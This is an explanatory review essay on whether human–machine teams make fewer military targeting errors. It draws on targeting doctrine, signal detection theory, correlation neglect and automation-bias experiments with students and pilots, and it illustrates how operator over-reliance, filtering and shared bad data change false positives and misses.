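# Do human–machine teams make fewer targeting errors? The evidence, including automation bias

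## Targeting errors and the ways people and machines share the work

Targeting is how armed forces find and identify possible targets, choose which to attack and approve each attack. Software now does part of this work. It searches satellite images for changes, matches phone numbers to names, labels vehicles in drone video and proposes targets. In this setting, a human–machine team is one or more people and one or more automated systems whose outputs together determine whether to fire. Whether such teams make fewer errors than people or machines alone is an empirical question, but governments have mostly written their rules about how much of the decision a person must keep.

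US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a Senate committee put the same phrase into its draft defence bill in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Britain calls for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website. These phrases assign responsibility but don't indicate how often the responsible person will be wrong.

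People make targeting errors fairly often even when they fully control the decision to fire. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations, attributed about half of all civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls with grass sickles for armed men. A machine advising those soldiers might have prevented some of their mistakes or added others, and the soldiers' presence does not show that it would have done either. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" creates a false sense of security, because the main dangers come from how people use these systems and over-rely on them. CNA wanted states to judge autonomous weapons by how often they attack something inadvertently, and to worry less about who pulls the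 trigger.

### From sensor data to a strike

U.S. joint targeting doctrine divides carrying out an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (Department of Defense, 2018). NATO doctrine covers a longer planning cycle, in which a board validates targets and the commander gives final approval. An error can enter at any step, and later staff tend to inherit it because they work from what earlier staff pass on.

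Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive explainer from a group that monitors civilian harm, illustrates the sequence with a fictional army watching a town from which its enemy has launched attacks. Algorithms scan satellite images for anything unusual and flag twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. Under the US doctrine this is the find step, and staff can treat such a detection as a potential target, keep watching it, discard it or put it on the no-strike list. A false positive (a civilian, friendly or otherwise protected person or object that the force treats as a valid target) can begin here if the algorithm flags ordinary traffic as abnormal. A miss, which is a valid target that nobody recognises as one, can also begin here. Misses at this step are hard to notice because an analyst may never look at a site that the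 algorithm did not flag.

In the identification step, a phone enters the area and sends a text that software translates as including the words "launching soon". The analyst on shift does not speak the dialect, and no translator is available. The system matches the SIM card to a 30-year-old man and scores his likely membership of the enemy force at seven out of ten, based on his calls, social media contacts and movements. Seven is the threshold for classing him as a fighter. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the score. In the US doctrine, the fix step should end with a positive identification and a location precise enough to attack. The identification in this fictional case could be false because the translation or score is wrong, somebody else is carrying the phone, or the analyst rushed the review. With a threshold of eight, the army would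 have classed fewer civilians as fighters but missed more fighters.

Sensors must then keep tracking the target. If they lose it, staff following the doctrine return to the fix step and possibly to the find step. This guards against a crew picking up a similar vehicle after an interruption and attaching a correct identification to the wrong object. In the Airwars story, command approves the analyst's report and sends a surveillance drone. Its software labels four people at the centre as military-aged males, based on their size and gait, and labels their loads as large boxes or crates. The analyst, who already has the translated text and the score in mind, concludes that the cargo is probably related to the recent attacks. An urgent recommendation to strike follows.

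The formal decision comes in the doctrine's target step. Staff check the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They choose a weapon, estimate collateral damage (harm to people and things near the target) and obtain approval. The approver can correct an earlier false positive only if the contrary evidence reaches them. CNA recounts that before a 2010 strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, image analysts told a drone crew that children were present, but the ground force that decided to engage never heard this. An approver can also cause a miss by rejecting a valid target. When one aircraft carries both sensors and weapons, the doctrine allows a much shorter approval process, which leaves fewer people to notice an early mistake.

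Crews should keep checking the target's identity during the engagement. The helicopter pilots in Uruzgan stopped firing when they saw people run from the vehicles in brightly coloured clothes, which suggested that they were women. Damage assessment follows the strike, and an error there can start the targeting cycle again. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) describes a strike near Raqqa, Syria, on a truck that a US task force believed was carrying explosives. The task force interpreted the visual effects of the hit as secondary explosions, took them as confirmation that the truck had carried explosives, and got approval to strike three buildings at what was more likely a cotton gin. The opposite mistake is to report a surviving target as destroyed, after which nobody looks for it.

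### What counts as a targeting error

Officials use the word "mistake" for several different events. A weapon may hit something other than what the staff or crew chose, for example because they entered the coordinates of the neighbouring house. Or it may hit what they chose, but they had misidentified it, for example by mistaking a farmer for a fighter. Both are targeting errors. A commander who expects civilian deaths, judges them proportionate to the military gain and approves the strike has not made a targeting error. The judgement may be wrong or even unlawful, but a better identification system would not have changed it.

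US practice treats identifying a target and judging proportionality as separate questions. McNeal explains in *Guest Post*, on the legal website Lawfare, that forces must first positively identify a target, and that no operation goes ahead if they fail. Official definitions sometimes combine the two questions. The 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, defined an "unintended engagement" to include both damage to things the operators never meant to target and "unacceptable levels of collateral damage". Anyone who counted errors by that definition would group misidentified targets with excessive collateral damage, and could not tell which of them a machine had changed.

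Bystanders whom nobody saw are hard to classify. In the US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, the military mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State fighter and also did not see children outside the frame of the drone's video, according to RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022). Hathaway and Khan put undetected civilians in a separate category. The staff are wrong about the facts, but they have not mistaken the bystanders for a target, so the error is not strictly a false positive. Software that finds people in video might reduce deaths among undetected bystanders without reducing misidentification, which is a reason to count the two errors separately.

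Misses also matter, though they get less attention. A force that never fires has no false positives, but the fighters it fails to recognise may go on to kill civilians or its soldiers.

### Four divisions of labour

In the simplest arrangement, a person identifies the target and decides whether to attack it without automated advice. Modern forces rarely work quite this way, but it is the baseline for judging whether machines help. In the second, a decision-support system, which is software that gives information or recommendations a person can accept or reject, helps find or identify targets, and a person "in the loop" must approve each engagement. In the third, a person "on the loop" supervises a system that acts unless somebody stops it. In the fourth, the machine selects and attacks targets alone once somebody has activated it, though people still decide where and when to switch it on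 and what it may attack.

Distraction has opposite effects depending on whether the operator is in the loop or on it. A system with an operator in the loop waits for approval before firing, so the likely error when the operator is distracted is a miss. With an operator on the loop, the system fires unless the operator stops it, so distraction lets any false positive go through.

US policy draws its categories in a similar way, based mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, says people routinely conflate "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and fully autonomous weapons. Decision-support software further complicates these categories, because it may choose the target while an ordinary aircraft drops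 the bomb. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

None of these labels measures how much checking people do. An analyst is "in the loop" whether they spend an hour or a few seconds on each recommendation.

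### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, even against contrary evidence. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which a person acts on the system's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. These categories do not correspond to false positives and misses. An operator who accepts a wrong label makes a commission error, which produces a false positive if the label is "hostile" and a miss if it is "friendly". An omission error can also produce a false positive, as when a supervisor on the loop fails to stop a bad shot because no warning appeared.

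Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak form from a strong one. In weak automation bias, the user never looks at the available contrary evidence, as when an analyst accepts the machine's score of seven without opening the file that would undermine it. In strong automation bias, the user has seen the contrary evidence, and may even have reached the right answer, but defers to the machine anyway. A display that shows the user the contrary evidence could help with the weak form, but someone who already knows that evidence and trusts the machine more needs a different remedy.

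Their example of the strong form comes from medicine. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathologists to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue, with and without AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the pathologists dropped their own assessment for the AI's. Switching improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one in 38. Only those 38, about 7 percent of all assisted estimates, are evidence of automation bias. A study that left out the 29 improvements, which the advice was meant to produce, would make the system look much worse than it was.

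Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is calibrated when reliance on a system matches the system's accuracy, however confident the user feels. They are answering the objection that a doctor who doubts her own judgement may be rational to defer. Their definition seems right, but it makes bias hard to diagnose from a single case, so it takes a run of cases to show that reliance is excessive. If a system is correct in nine out of ten disagreements, an operator who always defers will be wrong in the tenth but will still have followed a sensible policy.

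They also exclude operators who had no realistic chance to check. Citing reports about Israel's Lavender system in Gaza, they argue that when a commander allows a few seconds per target, the resulting deaths come from wrongful use of the software and not from the operator's bias. The three-minute review in the Airwars story is a borderline case. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that the bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

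The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, or less than the same advice from a person. Jovchevski and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm err later discounted or overrode it, even though it outperformed human judgement. An averse operator can also cause either type of targeting error, for example by overruling a correct warning that a vehicle is civilian. So making operators more sceptical does not necessarily make them more accurate.

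### What a fair test needs

Suppose a person makes 12 errors on a hundred images, a machine makes 8, and the two together make 10. An experimenter who compares the team only with the person will correctly report that the machine helps, while one who compares it only with the machine will correctly report that adding the person increases errors. All three figures are needed to show that the team does better than the person but worse than the machine. Researchers use the term complementarity when a team does better than either member would alone, which in this example means making seven errors or fewer.

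A fair test has the person alone, the machine alone and the team judge the same cases, with the same information and time. Otherwise, differences in their error rates may only reflect how hard their cases were. CNA points out that civilians are rare or easy to identify in some settings, such as under water, and a weapon that operates only there will have a good record for reasons unrelated to how well it identifies targets. The test should also report false positives and misses separately, since a team can lower its total errors by firing less or more often. CNA proposes that states compare rates of inadvertent engagement by autonomous and non-autonomous weapons. This would be useful but would not meet the standard above, because "non-autonomous" covers both a soldier with a rifle and a crew that follows software recommendations, which puts the person alone and the team in one group.

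Finally, measuring errors requires knowing the right answer, which is hard to establish in war. Hathaway and Khan examined US military assessments of alleged civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. Among cases that the military accepted as credible, the *New York Times* found that misidentification was involved in 4 percent. At the casualty sites that the newspaper's reporters visited, it was a major factor in 17 percent. The two sets of incidents differ, so the gap does not precisely measure official error, but a researcher who relied only on the military's files would probably greatly underestimate misidentification. CNA's figure for Afghanistan is higher still, at about half, but it counts casualties rather than incidents and comes from a war in which US troops often fired in self-defence at people who seemed to threaten them. Misses are even harder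 to count, because when nobody recognises a fighter, there is no strike to investigate.

Few studies combine controlled comparisons with real combat conditions. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the right answers and can give every group the same images, but the participants are often not soldiers and nobody dies if they are wrong. Investigators of real strikes can study soldiers making decisions that kill people, but they almost never have a record of what the person or the machine would have decided alone.

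## What probability theory predicts about the errors of a team

Signal detection theory describes how well an observer can tell a real event from background noise. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011), a chapter written for intelligence agencies, traces the theory to the military problem of detecting aircraft by radar. The observer can be a person, a machine or a team of both, so the theory can predict how many errors a human–machine team will make under given assumptions about how its members behave. It predicts a large improvement when the members err independently and combine their judgements well, but much of that improvement disappears when they share bad data or when the person stops checking.

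### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose an observer scores every candidate on how strongly it resembles a target. Real targets score higher on average than non-targets, but the two groups' scores overlap, since some farm trucks look like missile carriers. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within each group). An observer who guesses has a d′ of zero. Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, a report to the US Air Force, equates a d′ of 1 with about 69 percent correct answers and a d′ of 2 with about 84 percent. Those percentages hold when targets and non-targets are equally common and the observer treats both kinds of error as equally bad.

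The observer also needs a threshold, the score above which the answer is "target". Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, and d′ stays the same. Reducing both rates together requires a higher d′. An observer with a d′ of 1.5 and a threshold midway between the two averages mistakes about 23 percent of non-targets for targets and misses about 23 percent of targets. If the same observer raises the threshold enough to bring false positives down to 5 percent, misses rise to about 56 percent of targets.

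Researchers can calculate an observer's d′ as z(hit rate) minus z(false-positive rate). The hit rate is the share of real targets that the observer recognises, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve. A machine that flags 90 percent of real targets and 10 percent of everything else has a d′ of 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56. The calculation requires both rates, which is another reason for testers to report them separately.

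Thresholds can change after a bad experience. In 1987 the crew of the USS Stark did not treat an approaching Iraqi jet as hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. The next year the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed 290 civilians. McClelland thinks the Stark crew's error probably made commanders in the Gulf more willing to risk a false positive. Two incidents cannot establish that, but experiments have repeatedly found that people change their thresholds when there is a change in how bad one error is relative to the other.

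### Combining two judgements

When two observers judge the same candidate independently and the team combines their scores in the best possible way, its sensitivity is

d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²)

Two observers who each have a d′ of 1.5 make a team with a d′ of 2.12. Adding their scores doubles the gap between targets and non-targets, from 1.5 to 3. The random errors in the scores partly cancel, so the spread grows only by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Dividing 3 by 1.41 gives 2.12. If targets and non-targets are equally common and the threshold is midway between their average scores, the error rate falls from about 23 percent for one observer to about 14 percent for the team.

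Errors cancel less if the observers tend to make them on the same cases. For two equally sensitive observers whose errors have a correlation of r, the best possible team has a sensitivity of

d′ × √(2 / (1 + r))

where d′ is the sensitivity of each observer alone. If r is 0.5, the team's sensitivity is 1.73 and its error rate about 19 percent, so the correlation removes more than half of the reduction in errors. If r is 1, the second observer adds nothing. Both formulas are special cases of the equation that Sorkin gives for an ideal team of any size.

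The formulas also imply that a good analyst gains less from a machine than a poor analyst does. Adding an independent machine with a d′ of 1.5 raises d′ from 1 to 1.80 for a poor analyst, but only from 2.5 to 2.92 for a good one. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives the same diminishing return in a more general model.

These figures are upper limits, because they assume that the members share their full scores and give each score the ideal weight. In some of the conditions Sorkin tested, teams of people looking for a signal in noisy displays came fairly close, with a squared sensitivity at least 80 percent of the ideal. But participants gave slightly too much weight to sources whose estimates agreed with each other, even when those sources carried no more information than sources that disagreed. This is a problem where several sensors or reports may rest on the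 same original observation.

### Requiring both approvals, or accepting either

Armed forces seldom combine scores with ideal weights. A simpler rule counts a candidate as a target only if both the machine and the reviewer identify it as one. Another requires only one of them to do so. In a hypothetical unit with 1,000 candidates, 100 are real targets and 900 are not. The machine flags 90 percent of the real targets and 10 percent of the others. A human reviewer working alone accepts 80 percent of the real targets and 10 percent of the others. This example assumes for now that their errors are independent.

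| Arrangement | Real targets approved | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Reviewer alone | 80 | 20 | 90 |
| Both must agree | 72 | 28 | 9 |
| Either suffices | 98 | 2 | 171 |

Requiring both the machine and the reviewer to approve a target cuts false positives from the machine's 90 to 9, because the reviewer wrongly accepts only 10 percent of them. But misses rise from 10 to 28, because the reviewer also rejects a fifth of the real targets that the machine found. Accepting a target when either one approves it prevents most of the machine's misses but almost doubles its false positives.

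Part of the stricter rule's apparent benefit comes from caution, which the unit could also get by raising the machine's threshold. If the machine's scores follow bell curves and its d′ is 2.56, it would find about 59 real targets at a threshold high enough to limit it to 9 false positives. The team finds 72 with the same number of false positives. Those 13 extra targets measure the reviewer's contribution better than the 81 false positives that the stricter rule removed.

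Which rule makes fewer errors in total depends on how common targets are. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call requiring both approvals "diagnostic skepticism", which tends to suit rare conditions, and accepting either judgement "diagnostic alertness", which tends to suit common ones. In the example, requiring both approvals gives 37 errors, compared with 100 for the machine alone. If 900 of the 1,000 candidates were real targets, accepting either judgement would give 37 errors and requiring both would give 253. With 500 real targets, the machine alone would do best, with 100 errors, compared with 105 for accepting either judgement and 145 for requiring both. These totals treat a dead civilian and an escaped fighter as equally bad, which few commanders would accept, so a force has to decide how to weigh the two errors before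 it can say which rule is better.

More approvals are not always better either. If the unit also required the agreement of a second independent reviewer of the same quality, false positives would fall from 9 to about 1, but only 58 real targets would be approved. In *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, groups of five or seven people looking for a signal were most accurate when a simple majority decided, and accuracy fell as the rule became stricter.

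### Unchecked approvals and shared data

The figure of 9 false positives assumes that the reviewer examines every flag. If automation bias or a lack of time leads the reviewer to approve 70 percent of flags without checking them, 63 of the 90 false flags are approved unchecked. The reviewer examines the other 27 and wrongly accepts about 3, for a total of about 66 false positives. The number of real targets approved also rises, from 72 to about 85, because the reviewer wrongly rejects fewer of them.

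This team still makes fewer false positives than the machine alone. But if the machine's threshold were raised so that it made 66 false positives, it would find about 87 real targets, slightly more than the team. So although a human approves every strike, the unit could do at least as well by raising the threshold instead.

Suppose the reviewer checks every flag carefully, but half of the machine's false flags rest on bad data that the reviewer also uses, such as an old database entry that lists a building as a barracks. The reviewer finds the same entry and accepts all 45. Of the other 45 false flags, the reviewer accepts about 5, so the team makes about 50 false positives instead of 9. A stricter machine that also made 50 false positives would find about 83 real targets, compared with the team's 72. Checking more carefully would help only if the reviewer used a source that did not share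 the bad entry.

The separate records of the machine and the reviewer would not show this problem, because each could still wrongly accept 90 of the 900 non-targets when tested alone. Detecting it would require counting how often both were wrong about the same candidate. A commander who assumed their errors were independent would expect 72 of every 81 approvals, or 89 percent, to be correct, but the true figure would be about 59 percent.

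Economists call the commander's mistake correlation neglect: treating overlapping evidence as independent and so counting it twice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models its consequences mathematically. In the model, the person and the AI each hold a set of clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A person who allows correctly for the overlap and gives the AI the right weight never does worse than the person or the AI would alone, but one who neglects the overlap can do worse than with no AI.

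The size of the danger depends on the overlap and on the AI's capability, which in this model is proportional to the square of d′. A person may ignore the overlap and give the AI's evidence full weight. If that person already knows half of the AI's clues, the team beats both members as long as the AI's capability is below about 1.6 times the person's. Above that level, the AI alone does better than the team. If the person already knows nine tenths of the clues, the team beats both members only when the AI's capability is between about 0.8 and 1.07 times the person's. An AI below that range makes the person less accurate, because it adds too little new evidence to make up for the double counting.

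The model implies that giving the AI less weight than its accuracy seems to deserve can protect a person who double-counts shared evidence. It also lowers the capability at which the AI would do better alone. Kong and colleagues estimated these quantities for online workers answering exam questions with a chatbot's help, and found overlaps of about 0.2 in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. The workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the ideal weight, so distrust hurt their performance more than double counting did. An analyst and an algorithm that examine the same drone video probably share much more evidence than a worker and a chatbot do, so the high-overlap results are more relevant to targeting.

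### More candidates and rarer targets

These figures are all for 1,000 candidates. If the machine allows the unit to process 10,000, with the same share of real targets, the independent team that requires both approvals makes 90 false positives, as many as the machine alone made on the original 1,000. The team's error rate is unchanged, and it approves 720 real targets instead of 72, but it also wrongly approves ten times as many civilians and civilian buildings. A force could truthfully report that its new system was far more accurate than the old one while wrongly attacking just as many people.

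Reviewing more candidates can also make real targets a smaller share of the total, since a force usually starts with the most promising candidates. If the additional 9,000 candidates contained no real targets, the team would approve the same 72 real targets and about 99 false ones. Most approvals would then be wrong, even though the reviewer and the machine were as accurate as before. The team's error rate per candidate would still look very low, at just over 1 percent.

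The reason is that there are many more non-targets to flag wrongly. McClelland illustrates this with a drug test that detects 95 percent of users and wrongly flags 5 percent of other employees. If 20 of 1,000 employees use drugs, the test flags 19 of them and 49 non-users, so only 28 percent of the people it flags are users. In the targeting example, if only 10 of the 1,000 candidates were real targets, the machine would flag 9 of them and 99 non-targets. Requiring the reviewer's independent agreement would leave about 7 correct approvals and 10 false ones.

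Overall accuracy is a poor guide when targets are rare. If only 10 of 1,000 candidates are targets, an observer who rejects every candidate is 99 percent accurate but never finds a target. The share of non-targets that the team wrongly approves is more informative for a person living in the area. A commander about to authorise a strike would learn more from the share of approvals that are wrong, which depends on both the team's skill and how rare targets are.

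### What the reviewer never sees

In most workflows that require both approvals, the reviewer examines only what the machine has flagged. The reviewer therefore never sees the ten real targets that the machine misses in the example, and the team cannot find more than 90, however skilled the reviewer is. Accepting either judgement finds 98 only if the reviewer searches all 1,000 candidates without the machine's help, which removes much of the labour saving that the unit probably bought the software to achieve.

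Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues in *The Triage Trap* that this filtering is a separate danger from automation bias. The paper describes a commander who sees a single "best" target because the software has already discarded the alternatives. A commander with automation bias could still look at the contrary evidence, but training a commander in the triage trap to be more sceptical does not bring back the discarded alternatives.

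The filtering can cause false positives as well as misses. Suppose software flags a building because vans visit it at night and it has an aerial on the roof. A reviewer who sees only that building may find the pattern suspicious. If the software also showed twenty similar buildings that it had ranked slightly lower, the reviewer might realise that the pattern is common in the town. The 10 percent rate at which the reviewer accepts false flags therefore depends on how the evidence was selected, and could be higher when the machine selects it than when the reviewer searches independently.

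Talbert describes a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. An AI system monitoring hotel cameras failed to track a man who left by a side exit with his head lowered and a simple disguise, and it gave that camera feed a low priority. Another sensor later suggested that he had gone, so an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised him by his uneven walk. The analyst could correct the miss only because the unit had kept the footage and a separate sensor gave a reason to look at it. This one anecdote does not establish how often software hides something important, and Talbert gives no figure, but analysts are limited in their ability to recover misses when software screens the footage before they see it.

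### An alarm with a human monitor

A related problem arises when software monitors for danger and alerts a person, who then investigates. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled this arrangement with signal detection theory, treating the alarm and the person as two observers whose information partly overlaps. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold does not give the whole system its best performance, because it also affects the person's workload and responses.

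In the earlier example, suppose the designers fear misses and lower the machine's threshold until it flags 98 of the 100 real targets. With the same sensitivity, it would also flag about 275 of the 900 non-targets, so the reviewer would have 373 flags instead of 180. With enough time, the reviewer would reject nine tenths of the false flags, leaving about 28. If the reviewer has time for only 180 and approves the rest unchecked, the team makes about 155 false positives. If the reviewer discards the rest instead, the team misses about 62 real targets. A change intended to reduce misses could therefore greatly increase either kind of error.

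In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) summarise Sorkin and Woods's result that a person and an alarm together may outperform the person alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. This condition is harder to meet when the events are rare, because designers have to accept many false alarms for each real one to catch nearly all of them. In some air traffic control systems, more than half of the alarms may be false.

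How people respond to such a system depends on which error it makes. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer) distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it is silent. Frequent false alarms reduce compliance, so people respond slowly or ignore the alarm (the cry-wolf effect). Frequent misses reduce reliance, so people spend more time checking the raw data. Too much compliance produces commission errors, and too much reliance produces omission errors.

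In targeting, the effect of lost compliance depends on what the alarm is for. An operator who has seen many false target alerts may ignore a correct one and miss a target, while one who has seen many false warnings of civilians may ignore a real warning. A single measure of "trust in the machine" would not separate compliance from reliance.

The cry-wolf effect is not always harmful. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a simulated aircraft on course while an imperfect alert watched for approaching traffic. When the alert produced more false alarms and fewer misses, the pilots complied less, but they judged conflicts more accurately and flew better. They could check the traffic display themselves, and more than half of the passing aircraft were real conflicts. An analyst looking for a few fighters among thousands of civilians has less of both advantages, so the result may not apply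 to that work.

People don't adjust fully to how good the advice is, and they can rely on it too much or too little. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students responded throughout the experiment to warnings that had no value, especially when the warning was part of the display they had to judge. By contrast, *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that operators adjust their threshold too little in response to an aid's advice. Probability theory can be used to calculate how much either habit would worsen performance, but not to predict which one a particular operator will have.

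### When a team should beat both its members

A team can outperform each of its members only if at least one member knows something the other doesn't and the team uses that difference correctly. Low correlation between their errors helps, and negative correlation helps more, because each member then tends to be right where the other is wrong. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that when errors are negatively correlated, a decision-maker can adopt strategies that guarantee an improvement even without full knowledge of how good each source's information is.

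Whether the team realises this potential depends on the cases where its members disagree. Campagner and colleagues prove that a team that always accepts its members' shared judgements is more accurate than either member if and only if the person is right in most of the disagreements where the team sides with the person, and the machine is right in most of those where it sides with the machine. The independent team that requires both approvals meets these conditions. It follows the reviewer in rejecting 99 of the machine's flags, of which 81 are false and 18 are real targets. This corrects 81 errors and adds 18, so total errors fall from 100 to 37. If 500 of the 1,000 candidates were real targets, the reviewer would reject 45 false flags and 90 real targets, and the team would do worse than the machine. In the four of Campagner and colleagues' seven medical datasets where the team failed to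 beat its better member, the person's overrides of the AI were wrong more often than right.

A team can also gain by using each member for the cases it handles best. Suppose a machine errs on 5 percent of vehicles and 20 percent of people, while an analyst errs on 15 percent and 10 percent. If vehicles and people are equally common, each has an overall error rate of 12.5 percent. A team that follows the machine on vehicles and the analyst on people errs on 7.5 percent, while one that chooses between them by coin toss still errs on 12.5 percent. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, generalize this to teams whose error rate on each kind of case is a weighted average of the members' rates. They prove that such a team cannot beat both members if one member is better on every kind of case, or if the weights are the same for every kind of case. Their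 model does not let independent errors cancel out, which can help even two observers with identical strengths.

It is hard to know which member to follow when they disagree. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no fixed rule for turning the members' probabilities into a decision is guaranteed to match even the worse member, unless it essentially always follows the same one. This holds even when each member's probabilities are calibrated, so that 70 percent of the cases to which a member assigns 70 percent are targets. Averaging the probabilities can do worse than both members, and so can following whoever is more confident. For example, an analyst who is 95 percent sure may be right 95 percent of the time overall but much less often when the machine disagrees.

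Peng and colleagues identify an exception that suits a human reviewer. The team follows the machine by default, and the reviewer overrides it only when certain, for example when the video shows that a supposed rocket team is a group of children. This is safe only if the reviewer's certainty is always justified, and it does not correct less obvious errors. To do better, the team needs either members whose errors are independent or knowledge of how their errors coincide. An armed force cannot assume independence when its analysts and software use the same databases and video. To learn how the errors coincide, it would have to record the analyst's judgement before showing the machine's, keep both, and later establish what the target was.

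## Laboratory experiments on automation bias and monitoring

Probability theory can show how much harm unchecked approvals would do, but only experiments can show how often people accept a machine's advice without checking it. Psychologists began measuring this in the 1990s, mostly in simulated cockpits, because computers had taken over much of the monitoring in airliners. Later experiments were set in hospitals, and a few involved weapons. In most of the experiments, people missed problems that the machine missed and often followed advice that the available evidence contradicted. The total harm depended on how often the machine was wrong, which varies greatly between experiments and is seldom public for targeting software.

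### Students with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes it more fully. Eighty students each flew eight trials of about eight minutes on a desktop simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid was sometimes wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

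Each student faced 100 events. The aid was correct on 88, did not flag six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41 percent) of the six events it did not flag, compared with 0.18 (3 percent) for students without it. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 (65 percent) of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

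According to the abstract of the published paper, students without the aid outperformed those with it. This is true of the events on which the aid failed, but the NASA report shows that students with the aid did better across all 100 events.

| Average correct responses | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| 6 events it failed to announce | 5.82 | 3.56 |
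| 6 events on which it gave a wrong instruction | about 6 | 2.08 |
| All 100 events | 83.68 | 88.67 |

Following the aid blindly would have given 88 correct responses. Students who had the aid did about as well as that, and five points better than students who worked without it. The aid added about 0.13 correct responses per event when it was right and removed about 0.52 when it was wrong. At those rates, it would have stopped helping once it was wrong on about one event in five. This estimate is rough because people would probably rely less on a worse aid.

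The total also weights every event equally. The aid prevented about 11 ordinary lapses and caused about six mistakes that students almost never made without it. If those six mistakes had been much more harmful than the lapses, the aid would have done harm overall despite the higher score.

The students followed the aid even though they thought it made mistakes. On average they guessed it was about 82 percent reliable, both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, when the true figure was 94 percent for each. Those who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) lists the explanations that Skitka and her colleagues considered: people avoid mental effort, they work less hard when they share a task, and they may treat a computer as an authority. The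 experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but it suggests that telling operators a system's true error rate would not be enough to prevent these errors, because the students already thought the aid was less reliable than it was.

### Professional pilots

Tests on pilots help show whether the students' errors were simply due to carelessness. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who were used to computerised cockpits, in simulated flights where they could make both omission and commission errors. Aviation Today describes one such test, on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots that the cockpit had five other indicators of an engine fire besides the computer's warning message. During the flight, the computer displayed a false fire warning, and virtually all the pilots shut down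 the engine.

Afterwards, the same pilots wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. They knew the correct procedure but did not follow it. An armed force therefore cannot rely on what its analysts say, or on the procedure they are supposed to follow, to learn how they verify targets.

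This test had no comparison group that flew without the computer's warning. Aviation Today mentions a separate experiment in which 25 percent of the pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 percent of the crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically.

### Watching a machine that usually works

People have trouble watching for rare events even without automation. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth, studying a problem with radar operators in Britain's air force, found that people watching a dial for small, rare signals missed more of them after about half an hour. Automation adds a problem that psychologists call complacency, in which people watch an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants.

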